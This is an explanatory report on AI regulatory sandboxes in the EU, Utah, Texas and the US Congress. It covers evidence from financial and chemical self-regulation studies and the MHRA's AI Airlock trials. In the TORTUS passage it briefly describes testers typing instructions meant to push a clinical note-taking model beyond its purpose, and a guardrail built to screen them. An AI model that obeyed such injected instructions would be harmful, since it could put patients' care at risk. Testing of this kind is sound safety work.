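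Article 60 of the Act sets separate rules for testing high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The company files a plan with the market surveillance authority and may treat the plan as approved if it gets no reply within 30 days, unless national law rules that out. It then has six months to run the test, with a possible extension of six more. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before they start. They must know the test's purpose and length, their right to leave and how to ask for the system's output about them to be reversed or disregarded. They also receive an identification number for the test and the company's contact details. Police forces may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that the people involved suffer no negative effect.

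People in a sandbox trial rely more on the safeguards the regulator negotiates than people in trials outside a sandbox, who can point to a list of rights in the Act. According to the Commission's page on *Article 58*, an authority that considers a real-world test must agree its terms with the participating firm, including appropriate safeguards for fundamental rights, health and safety. Where the Article 60 rules on testing plans apply, the amended Article 57 requires the firm to include its testing plan in the sandbox plan. Other laws on human trials continue to apply.

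The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made it easier to test AI outside sandboxes. Article 60 originally covered systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and now also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For AI in vehicles, aircraft and some other products, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A state that allows them must write a testing framework with "effective governance and accountability arrangements". The article does not define the phrase, so each government will have to decide who must answer for the tests, to whom, and what they must explain.

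Article 60 allows firms to test outside a sandbox, so the main attractions of entering one are advice and protection from fines.

### Fines, damages and the power to stop a test

The AI Act's duties still apply inside a sandbox, and a participant is protected from fines only if it follows both the official guidance and the agreed plan. Otherwise, most breaches can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

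Article 57(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also protects a firm from fines under another EU or national law if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. A data protection authority's staff can spot a misuse of personal data that the AI regulator would miss, but by joining the project and advising the firm they may give up the power to fine it.

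The firm also remains liable for damage. If a company tests recruitment software in a sandbox and it wrongly screens out a qualified applicant, the applicant can sue under whatever liability law applies, and the company cannot plead the sandbox as a defence. The Regulatory Review notes a criticism that this liability may deter developers from joining. Removing it would leave the applicant to bear the loss from a failed test, and applicants usually have less say in the test than developers do.

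The right to sue is of little use to people who do not know about the test or cannot prove what went wrong. Participants learn about the test when they are asked to consent to it, but evidence of the software's faults is more likely to be in the authority's records or the exit report. The firm has a say in whether the exit report is published.

An authority can also stop a trial. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains that the firm must adequately mitigate any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges during development or testing. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority may suspend the test or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently. This is a high threshold, and the authority does not have to suspend even when it is met. The draft also allowed suspension when a firm broke the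 terms of its plan or asked to stop for good reason.

The authority reports a suspension to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act. The draft used "suspension" and "termination" loosely, so the EDPS asked for a clear statement that the authority must report temporary stops to the AI Office as well as permanent ones. None of these provisions requires the authority to warn the public, so a customer considering the same product might learn of the suspension only from an annual report, if that report names the product.

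### Who may read the exit report

At the end of a project the authority can issue two documents. Under the draft, the written proof, which the firm has to request, would list the activities "successfully carried out" and the legal requirements that the trial examined, and state whether the firm completed the project. The exit report would cover the same points and add the regulatory problems, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents and the lessons for similar cases. The draft required the authority to deliver the exit report within two months.

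A firm could therefore show customers the written proof and withhold the less flattering document. The draft did not forbid this, but neither document had the legal status of a declaration of conformity, the formal statement that a product meets the Act's requirements. The final recitals add that leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to sell.

Both documents can nevertheless help a product reach the market. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify products under EU law) should take them "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. This is sensible if the trial was rigorous, because it avoids repeating tests. It also means that these bodies may shorten their checks on the basis of a report that the public cannot read.

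Under Article 57(8), an exit report can be published only if the firm and the authority both explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the European AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, need the firm's consent to read it. The firm can therefore veto access for most possible readers of a report about itself. Defenders of this veto usually argue that firms would otherwise stay away from the sandbox or hide their problems from the regulator, which is plausible for trade secrets but less persuasive for a serious incident that injured somebody.

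To make more information public, the Commission's draft would have required the authority to publish the report if the firm agreed, removing officials' power to block it. A separate paragraph let the authority publish non-confidential "key findings" and did not mention the firm's consent. The EDPS asked how the two paragraphs related, and in particular whether the authority could publish key findings only after a firm had refused to release the full report.

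Much then depends on what counts as confidential. Under the draft, the firm had to identify in the sandbox plan, at the start of the project and as best it could, which information might be confidential. Everything else was presumed open to disclosure. In the repair-queue example, the firm might have marked its error rates as commercially sensitive before anyone knew that one in five reports from tenants with poor English went to the wrong place. It could then have refused to release the exit report. The regulator could still have published a finding that repair software may disadvantage people who write poor English, which would help other developers but would not tell a tenant whether her own landlord used the product.

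The recitals of the final regulation call for transparency and wide sharing of results, but also for authorities to respect confidentiality. Under the recitals, published reports should be in an official EU language, preferably one that many foreign firms can read. An implementing regulation cannot overrule the Act it implements, so a firm can still refuse publication of the full report.

Annual reports depend less on the firm's goodwill. Each authority must report to the AI Office and the Board on progress, results, incidents and lessons. Article 57(16) requires it to put the report "or abstracts thereof" online. The draft referred only to publishing the reports, not abstracts, and the EDPS pointed out the mismatch. The difference matters because an authority could satisfy the Act with a page or two that leaves out every awkward case. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens,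 so a sandbox that opens on the last permitted day in August 2027 will have its first report due in August 2028.

Article 77 lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documentation about high-risk systems. In terms of Bovens's three questions, this gives the EU scheme a forum with a right to question somebody. However, the EDPS found that the Act does not explain how a sandbox authority should consult these bodies about risks that arise during a trial. They are unlikely to request documentation about a project if they do not know it exists.

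### A duty that most member states have yet to meet

The Omnibus gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have a sandbox running. A country can meet the obligation by setting up a joint sandbox with other countries. The final recitals encourage governments to run pilots before they have formally chosen their authorities.

The best available count comes from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that she found in August 2025 that only Spain had a sandbox running. Five other member states were building one, four had announced plans to, and 16 had not disclosed any plans. These figures add up to 26, one short of the EU's membership. The Regulatory Review's figure of one sandbox in May 2026 has no source and may repeat her count.

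Ahern's count of one operational sandbox is open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute had already listed Denmark as having one in May 2025. The disagreement probably comes from whether a national scheme that offers AI developers legal advice counts as the sandbox the Act requires. On either count, fewer than a tenth of member states had an operational sandbox a year before the original deadline.

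Marcelin says one reason for the delay is that the Commission had not yet adopted its detailed rules, so governments had to design their schemes and train staff without them. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Ahern identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the three challenges. Spain benefited from starting early. It admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and its AI agency used the experience to write compliance guidelines.

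The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole Union, under a new Article 57(3a). It would take systems that the AI Office supervises, chiefly products built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, such as a chatbot from a large AI laboratory. It would also cover AI in the biggest online platforms and search engines. Small and medium-sized firms would have priority, although large companies make most of these products. The AI Office would both advise participants and enforce the rules, so the protection from fines would bind the only authority entitled to impose them under the Act.

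EU governments have also agreed a non-binding Council recommendation on common principles for sandboxes in fields outside the AI Act. The Commission proposed the principles on 9 September 2026 for areas "not yet covered by EU legislation", according to the press release in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026), so they seem not to apply to the AI Act's sandboxes. Member states agreed the text in early December, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported.

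Under the recommendation, each government should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidentiality, and have a procedure for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. Unlike the AI Act, the recommendation includes the possibility of temporary exemptions from legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, not just administrative coordination. If he is right, governments will use trials partly to find out which rules they can do without. Outsiders would then need the results to judge whether a rule was unnecessary, but a recommendation cannot oblige anyone to publish them.

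### Utah, Texas and the federal waiver bill

The EU wrote a comprehensive AI law first and added sandboxes to help firms comply with it. Utah and Texas have much lighter AI laws, and their sandboxes mainly offer relief from other state rules that might hinder a product.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 set up a state AI office that can sign what the statute calls "regulatory mitigation" agreements with individual firms. An agreement can reduce fines, give the firm time to correct a violation before any penalty applies, and specify when the firm must compensate users. It must also limit the test, for instance by area or by the number and type of users, and list the safeguards. Under the law as passed in 2024, an agreement could last 12 months and be extended once for another 12. To qualify, a firm must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan to monitor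 the risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of softer enforcement.

Any state rule that the agreement does not change still applies, so the relief is narrower than a general exemption. The statute does not specify what relief a particular firm has received, so a user who wants to know which protections have been relaxed has to see the agreement itself. The statute requires the office to report annually to a legislative committee on participation, findings and outcomes, and to propose legislation based on them. This gives the legislature a regular opportunity to question the office, though not necessarily the firm.

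Texas offers broader relief for longer. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company may test a system for up to 36 months without a licence or registration that state law would otherwise require. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs the programme, and any agency whose rules are affected must also approve the test. The department can extend a test for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a rule that the programme has waived.

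Some rules in the Texas law cannot be waived, including its bans on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general can enforce these rules against participants as against anyone else. Applicants must assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety and explain how they would deal with harm. Once admitted, participants report every quarter on how the system performs, how they handle its risks, and what feedback they receive from consumers and others affected. These reports would be useful to outsiders, but they go to the department, which must protect trade secrets and other sensitive information. Legislators receive an annual report with the number of participants, the systems' overall performance and impact, and recommended changes to the law.

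The federal proposal goes further because it would apply to national rules and put the White House in charge. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to his committee. Under the bill as introduced, a company developing or using AI could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation, and the office would pass the request to the agency responsible for the rule. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

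Cruz argued that many federal rules date from before modern AI and obstruct products their drafters never imagined. He presented the bill as part of a light-touch approach that would help American companies stay ahead of China. He said it would not give companies a free pass, because applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how they would reduce those risks. Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers, so that it could see which rules companies repeatedly asked to have waived and consider changing them permanently. This extends the argument that regulators learn from trials to repealing rules as well as writing them.

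The main weakness is that if the responsible agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency. An agency that regulates medical devices or aircraft has specialists who know why a rule exists. A small policy office near the president has fewer of them and more reason to care about the administration's technology goals. The ten-year limit is also long for an experiment. By then a product could have millions of users, and the company could argue, with some justification, that restoring the old rule would harm them. A shorter limit and a final say for the expert agency would meet both objections while keeping a federal sandbox.

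All of these schemes require reports, but the reports differ in who receives them and whether they identify a product. The table lists the requirements in each text.

| Legal text | What has to be published or reported | What can stay out of public view |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 57: exit report | Nothing, unless the firm and the authority both agree | The whole report |
| AI Act, Article 57: annual report | The report or an abstract, online | Details left out of the abstract |
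| AI Act, Article 59: reuse of personal data | A short summary of the project, its objectives and expected results | Actual results; sensitive police, border and asylum data |
| AI Act, Article 60: real-world tests outside a sandbox | Registration in an EU database | The entry, unless the company agrees to open it to the public |
| Commission's draft of December 2025 | Annual reports; exit reports if the firm agrees | Key findings, which the authority may publish but need not; information marked confidential |
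| Council recommendation of December 2026 | Nothing binding | Whatever national law allows |
| Utah's 2024 statute | Yearly report to a legislative committee on participation, findings and outcomes | Test details that the yearly report omits |
| Texas's AI law | Yearly report to the legislature on participants' number, performance and impact | Trade secrets and other sensitive details in firms' quarterly reports |
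| SANDBOX Act, as introduced | Regular reports to Congress on waived or modified rules | Test details that those reports omit |

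## Statistical studies of financial sandboxes and industry self-regulation

To find out whether a sandbox or self-regulation scheme changes anything for firms or their customers, researchers compare firms that joined with firms that didn't. The most useful comparisons come from Britain's financial sandbox, where economists tracked fundraising, and the American chemical industry, where they tracked pollution. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of an AI sandbox by early December 2026, so these older schemes are the nearest evidence.

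### Fundraising by firms in the FCA's sandbox

The FCA admitted its first five cohorts of firms between November 2016 and April 2019, accepting 118 of 375 applicants. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, looked these firms up in PitchBook, a commercial database of investments. They excluded firms with incomplete records and those that belonged to large companies such as HSBC, then followed the remaining 56 quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

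Cornelli and colleagues used the staggered entry dates to compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA would accept in later cohorts. Each later cohort can serve as a comparison group until it enters. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because young firms tend to raise more money as they grow and investors may be growing more interested in the whole industry.

Suppose the first cohort raised an average of £100,000 a quarter before entry and £160,000 afterwards. Over the same period, the average for firms that had not yet entered rose from £100,000 to £130,000. General growth then accounts for £30,000 of the first cohort's £60,000 increase, and the other £30,000 is the estimated effect of the sandbox. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the sandbox, the first cohort's average would have grown by the same amount as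 that of the later cohorts.

By this method, firms raised about 15% more after they entered the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. The effect was strongest in the first year and faded after about two. Young and small firms gained most, and money from foreign and first-time investors increased more than money from investors who already knew the firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained about half as much as the rest. Cornelli and colleagues infer that the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm and saves the firm some of the cost of understanding the rules.

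The direction of this result is more reliable than the figure of 15%. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Cornelli and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the amount. The size of the estimate then depends on the unit of money. An increase from nothing to $1 million counts as log(1 + 1) ≈ 0.7 if the data are in millions of dollars, but as log(1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 if they are in dollars. Cornelli and colleagues also found a positive effect with models designed for data with many zeros, so an increase of some size is credible.

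### How selection can look like success

Sandbox firms also survived more often, with about 75% still operating in early 2022, compared with about 60% of a comparison group. This time, Cornelli and colleagues drew the comparison group from firms that never entered the sandbox and matched them to the participants by age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's sex. Such a comparison can show an effect where none exists if the regulator picks firms that were likely to succeed anyway.

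In a hypothetical sandbox that has no effect on survival, strong firms survive 90% of the time and weak firms 40%, whether or not they take part. The regulator selects for genuine innovation and a well-prepared test plan, so it admits 70 strong firms and 30 weak ones. A researcher then matches them with 100 outside firms of the same age, industry and city. Only 40 of these are strong, but the researcher can't tell because no database records strength.

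| Group | Strong firms | Weak firms | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sandbox | 70, of which 63 survive | 30, of which 12 survive | 75 of 100 |
| Outside the sandbox | 40, of which 36 survive | 60, of which 24 survive | 60 of 100 |

The hypothetical gap is the same as the real one, even though the sandbox did not cause it. The real gap may have a different cause, but the survival figures alone can't rule out this explanation. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, since they also wanted to enter and thought they were ready, but the FCA does not publish their names.

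Comparing earlier cohorts with later ones largely avoids this error, because the FCA selected both. But a firm may apply to the sandbox when its product is nearly ready, which is also when it looks for investors. If every firm raised £1 million in the quarter its prototype first worked, and entered the sandbox in that same quarter, each firm's £1 million would look like an effect of the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms were not already raising more in the year before entry, and that the cohorts were similar in most recorded respects. They acknowledge that entry was not random, and neither check would detect that a prototype had first worked in the quarter of entry.

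### A second study of the same sandbox

The Oxford economists Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five cohorts in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* and found much less benefit to participants. They paired each sandbox firm that was no more than seven years old at entry with a fast-growing start-up chosen at random from the same industry and founding year. This gave them 46 pairs with usable accounts and 38 with usable fundraising records.

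Their method separates differences that existed before firms entered the sandbox from changes after entry, which a simple comparison cannot do. Pre-existing differences explained the results better. Sandbox firms averaged 22 employees against 11 in the comparison group and raised money in 17% of quarters against 13%, but neither measure changed by a statistically significant amount after entry. Hellmann and colleagues then dropped the comparison firms and compared only sandbox firms that entered at different dates, as Cornelli and colleagues had done. Fundraising still showed no significant rise, though there was weak evidence that firms took on more staff.

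Cornelli and colleagues compared each firm with its own past record, while Hellmann and colleagues compared firms within an industry. Cornelli and colleagues also let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. Hellmann and colleagues suggest this may explain part of the disagreement.

Sample size matters at least as much. Hellmann and colleagues' main estimate is a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of raising money in a quarter, and their figures imply a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That range includes the 3.1-point rise found in the earlier study. Their 38 pairs of firms are too few to detect a modest effect on fundraising, so the study does not show that the sandbox has no effect.

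The study's more original finding concerns firms that never entered the sandbox. Each additional sandbox entrant in an industry was associated with about 9% more new high-growth companies in that industry two quarters later. The study found no such rise before sandbox entry, which is evidence against the idea that the FCA simply admitted firms from industries that were already booming. But it covered only 23 industries and found no association one quarter or four quarters after entry, so the result may be partly due to chance.

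Imitation could explain the pattern. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms knew the regulator would probably accept the same arrangement, which made it cheaper to start a competitor, as the FCA intended. The study does not examine whether a quiz protects investors from losing their savings.

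### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A financial firm in the FCA's sandbox deals with a regulator that can refuse it a licence, whereas Responsible Care began as the chemical industry's programme for supervising itself. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched the programme in October 1989, when public opinion had turned against the industry after disasters such as the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

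Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing cuts in waste but set no targets for them. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. Nobody from outside had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

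King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government, so King and Lenox had figures for both members and non-members. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry.

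The firms that joined were already dirtier than their competitors, and they then improved more slowly. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

Selection worked here in the opposite direction from the FCA's sandbox. The FCA chose its participants and seems to have preferred strong firms, whereas the chemical association admitted any firm that adopted its codes, and dirty firms had good reason to join. King and Lenox argue that a shared code creates a "smoke screen" because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. After an accident, a firm with a poor record can also point to its membership to show that it followed accepted practice.

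The evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, members' slower progress relative to the industry was no longer statistically significant, although the gap in total emissions remained. Members may also have reported their pollution more accurately than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

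Two later studies used instrumental variables to address firms' self-selection. The method relies on a factor that pushes firms to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome, and uses only the variation in membership explained by that factor. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme. A companion study of 2,963 plants, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership reduced accidents. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

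### Inspection and penalties

King and Lenox blamed the programme's failure on the lack of penalties. They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute twice passed its own assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from informed outsiders. This is a reasonable inference, but it comes from comparing two very different industries. Nuclear operators were fewer and competed less with each other.

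The chemical association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002 and required independent certification from 2005, which allowed a better test of whether outside checks improve self-regulation. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that the requirement had no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* also reports no discernible average effect on emissions from 821 plants over the same years. An outside check may achieve little if the standard contains no firm targets and companies face little penalty for failing it.

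Self-regulation seems to work better with government inspection. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep that promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

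Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their results partly support Braithwaite's pyramid, in which persuasion works because the regulator could take harsher action. They also suggest a limit to the pyramid, since if a regulator threatens a firm and then asks for a promise, the firm may make one only to escape the threat. King later argued similarly in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

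Responsible Care, a voluntary scheme, did not stop the government from passing binding rules, though stricter law might have come sooner without it. In 1988, 87% of the programme went beyond what the law required, according to Quality Digest, a trade magazine. By 2002 the figure was 25%, because regulation had caught up.

### What nobody measured, and what carries over to AI

Neither study of the FCA's sandbox measured what happened to customers. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or competition. Like Hellmann and colleagues, they did not examine whether customers lost money or knew they were part of a trial, or whether the FCA later took action against firms that had been in the sandbox. A firm that sold a harmful product, attracted investors and stayed in business would count as a success in both studies.

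The chemical studies measure something closer to the public's interest, because toxic emissions harm people outside the company. King and Lenox could measure these emissions only because a binding law made every large plant report the same information, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of those industries. To learn whether a sandbox makes repair-queue software fairer, for example, a researcher would need error rates from landlords whose supplier never entered one, and no law requires anyone to publish those rates.

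AI sandboxes are also too small for this kind of analysis. A study needs about 150 participants and 150 comparison firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in survival as large as 75% against 60%. The first two phases of the MHRA's AI Airlock and the 2025 intake of Spain's sandbox each had about a dozen participants. With so few firms, a regulator could learn more by measuring how well their products perform. For example, if the MHRA had also measured the error rates of some rejected products at the start and end of the trial, it could have seen whether the accepted ones improved faster.

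The funding results probably apply only partly to AI sandboxes. Financial firms usually need a licence before they can trade, and the FCA's sandbox makes one easier to get, which is valuable to investors. Medical AI is in a similar position, but most other AI products need no licence. The gains also went to small, young firms. Cornelli and colleagues found none for participants that belonged to large listed companies, so their results provide little evidence about the biggest AI developers.

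Responsible Care is a closer parallel to AI companies' promises about their own conduct. Self-regulation has one advantage in AI, because the few companies that build frontier models are famous, whereas the public could not tell one chemical company from another, so a weak AI company would find it harder to hide behind a shared code. It also has a disadvantage, because AI companies have far more freedom to choose what they measure than chemical companies, whose emissions are measured in pounds. If the split between accidents and pollution holds for AI as well, voluntary programmes will do more about faults that lose developers money or customers than about faults that harm people who never chose the product, such as a tenant whose landlord bought the software.

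## What AI sandboxes have tested and reported

Regulators have admitted too few firms to AI sandboxes for a statistical study, but some of those firms have measured how well their products work. The AI Airlock, the British medical sandbox, has the fullest public record. Utah's programme, by contrast, lets software renew prescriptions for real patients but seems to have released no error rates. Elsewhere, authorities have mostly published legal advice and general lessons.

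### The Airlock's pilot

About 40 developers applied for the Airlock's pilot during two weeks in autumn 2024, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Two staff members assessed each application for a possible benefit to patients, a new idea, an unsolved regulatory problem and readiness for testing. Nine applicants reached the shortlist and five won places. One of the five became insolvent and withdrew.

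AutoMedica, one of the four that finished, makes SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions using official British treatment guidelines. The software looks up relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The company put 436 medical questions to SmartGuideline and to a model without the look-up step. The model without look-up gave invented information in 23 cases, and SmartGuideline did so in none.

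SmartGuideline could still invent something in one answer out of 150, even though no inventions were found in the 436 answers tested. If a system invents something in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing no inventions in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 436 answers, that chance falls below 5% only once *p* exceeds about 3/436, or 0.7%. A busy hospital would notice inventions at a rate of one in 150 within days. The improvement over the plain model is nevertheless too large to be luck.

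Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a dashboard that monitors other companies' AI products in hospitals. It reviewed 180 reports at two sites and found that clinicians at one were relying too heavily on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure and inexperience contributed. OncoFlow tested ways of explaining an AI system's treatment suggestions to cancer doctors.

Philips ran the weakest test. It used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another model to judge their quality. The MHRA acknowledges that the reports were based on a dataset also used to train the model, so the test was not independent. Philips also ran out of time to check whether its software's summaries were clinically correct.

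The Airlock team did not see the test datasets or review the companies' technical files. It considered this appropriate because the pilot was meant to find gaps in the rules, not to decide whether a product complied with them. That is a fair reason, but AutoMedica's figure of zero is still the company's own count.

### How often TORTUS's notes overstepped

TORTUS's second-phase trial produced the most detailed results of any Airlock project. Its main measure was drift, the unsupported content in a draft note that could affect a clinical decision. In one note, the software wrote that the patient had worked at a desk and had no known exposure to asbestos, although the transcript did not support this. A doctor reading the note later might rule out asbestos-related lung disease too soon.

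TORTUS measured drift by splitting each note into passages and comparing them with the transcript. It sent every unsupported passage to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, with three yes-or-no questions: whether the passage would lead to a new or different diagnosis, whether it would lead someone to start, stop or change a medicine, and whether it could affect any other clinical decision. A yes to any of the three counted as drift.

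For real consultations, TORTUS ran extra copies of its software in the background with the two safety mechanisms switched on or off. This did not change the clinician's note, and TORTUS did not store or look at the patient's data. The following table, from the case report the MHRA published, gives the share of notes with at least one passage of drift.

| Safety mechanisms in use | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
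|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

These figures describe the same notes as the company's headline result, a fall from 2.9% of passages to 1.3%. They look much worse because they count every note with at least one drifting passage. If a note has 17 passages and each has a 2.9% chance of drift, the chance that at least one drifts is 1 − 0.971¹⁷, or about 39%. At 1.3%, it is about 20%. A patient has one note for each consultation, so the share of notes is the more useful figure for patients. Even with both mechanisms on, one in five real notes contained something unsupported that might influence the patient's care.

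The Shell, which removes or rewrites unsupported statements, clearly worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail, which screens what clinicians type into the software, helped mainly in the simulations, where testers had added typed text to every consultation, including instructions meant to push the software beyond its purpose. Real clinicians typed something in only about 15% of consultations and rarely tried to misuse the product. The small rise from 17% to 20% when the guardrail was added to the Shell is no evidence of harm, since the company's statistical analysis found no significant effect in either direction. The MHRA concluded more generally from the guardrail's results that manufacturers who rely on artificial attacks may prepare for rare conditions and miss the ordinary variation that occurs in practice.

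One important limit of the trial is that a language model decided what counted as drift. TORTUS had hoped that a workshop of regulators, clinicians and other experts would help write a checklist for clinicians to apply to the notes, but the workshop did not get that far. The company later completed the checklist's questions and gave them to GPT-5.2. In another second-phase project, the MHRA found that a language model's judgement was not enough on its own to assure a product's safety.

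The other limit is that TORTUS reported on what its software added but not what it left out. Precision is the share of passages that were supported, so a note that omitted a patient's chest pain could still have scored 100%. In real notes, precision rose from 97.0% to 98.9% with both mechanisms on.

TORTUS and the MHRA drew somewhat different conclusions. TORTUS, which had certified its product as Class I, wrote that drift could move the product into "Class IIa functional territory", the next risk class up. The MHRA agreed that a language model's behaviour alone can take a device beyond its stated purpose. But under British rules a device's class depends on what its maker intends it to do, so the agency treats invented statements as faults for the maker to control and monitor. The agency did not set a rate of drift above which a product must change class, and workshop participants could not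 agree on where note-taking ends and decision support begins.

The MHRA recommended clearer guidance on how these products qualify as medical devices. Its expert advisers had pointed out that nobody verifies the statement of intended purpose when a Class I device enters the market. The agency suggested it might publish those statements, which would let hospitals and patients compare a product's stated purpose with what it does.

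Workshop participants also raised doubts about the main remaining safeguard, the clinician who checks each note. They expected clinicians to check less carefully as the software became more reliable, so the few remaining errors might be the hardest to catch. The MHRA concluded that manufacturers should monitor human review throughout a product's life, for example by recording how long clinicians spend on it.

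### From the second phase to new rules

The MHRA advertised for up to four candidates in the second phase and took seven, but only three tested a product. These were TORTUS, NHS England with a tool that summarises patients' hospital stays, and Panakeia with software that reads images of bowel cancer tissue. The other four brought their products or plans to a workshop, so they contributed mostly informed opinion.

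The workshops could still be revealing. Numan, which runs a weight-loss service, wanted to know whether its chatbot, Nu, would become a medical device if it explained patients' blood tests as well as coaching them on diet and exercise. Workshop participants gave weight to labels and disclaimers when they discussed the question in general terms, but once they saw specific versions of the product, they judged it mostly by what it did. The MHRA concluded that manufacturers cannot rely on disclaimers to keep a product outside medical device rules.

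Other candidates used the workshops to present claims that nobody tested there. Octopath claimed that its software finds 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists do. Chemical staining suggested that many of the extra detections were real. If so, a comparison with pathologists would wrongly count them as errors. The MHRA used the 32% figure to illustrate this problem but did not endorse it.

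The second phase led to 31 recommendations. The clearest connection with binding law concerns software updates. A manufacturer may want to improve an AI product every few months, and a new assessment each time would be slow. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer and its assessor agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and what evidence each one needs. Candidates told the MHRA that the lack of legal provision for such plans was a serious obstacle. While the agency was writing its report, draft regulations appeared that would introduce these plans for devices that an outside body must approve.

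Defenders of sandboxes hope for this, but the timing suggests officials had begun drafting the regulations before the second phase ended. The Airlock therefore probably did not prompt them, though it may have supported or improved them.

The MHRA states that its second-phase report is not formal guidance. The findings also went to a commission that the agency had set up to advise on future regulation. The commission's evidence report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* (2026), has a chapter on the Airlock. The commission made its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a cross-government response was to follow separately. More than two years after the Airlock began, its influence on the rules was still mostly limited to recommendations.

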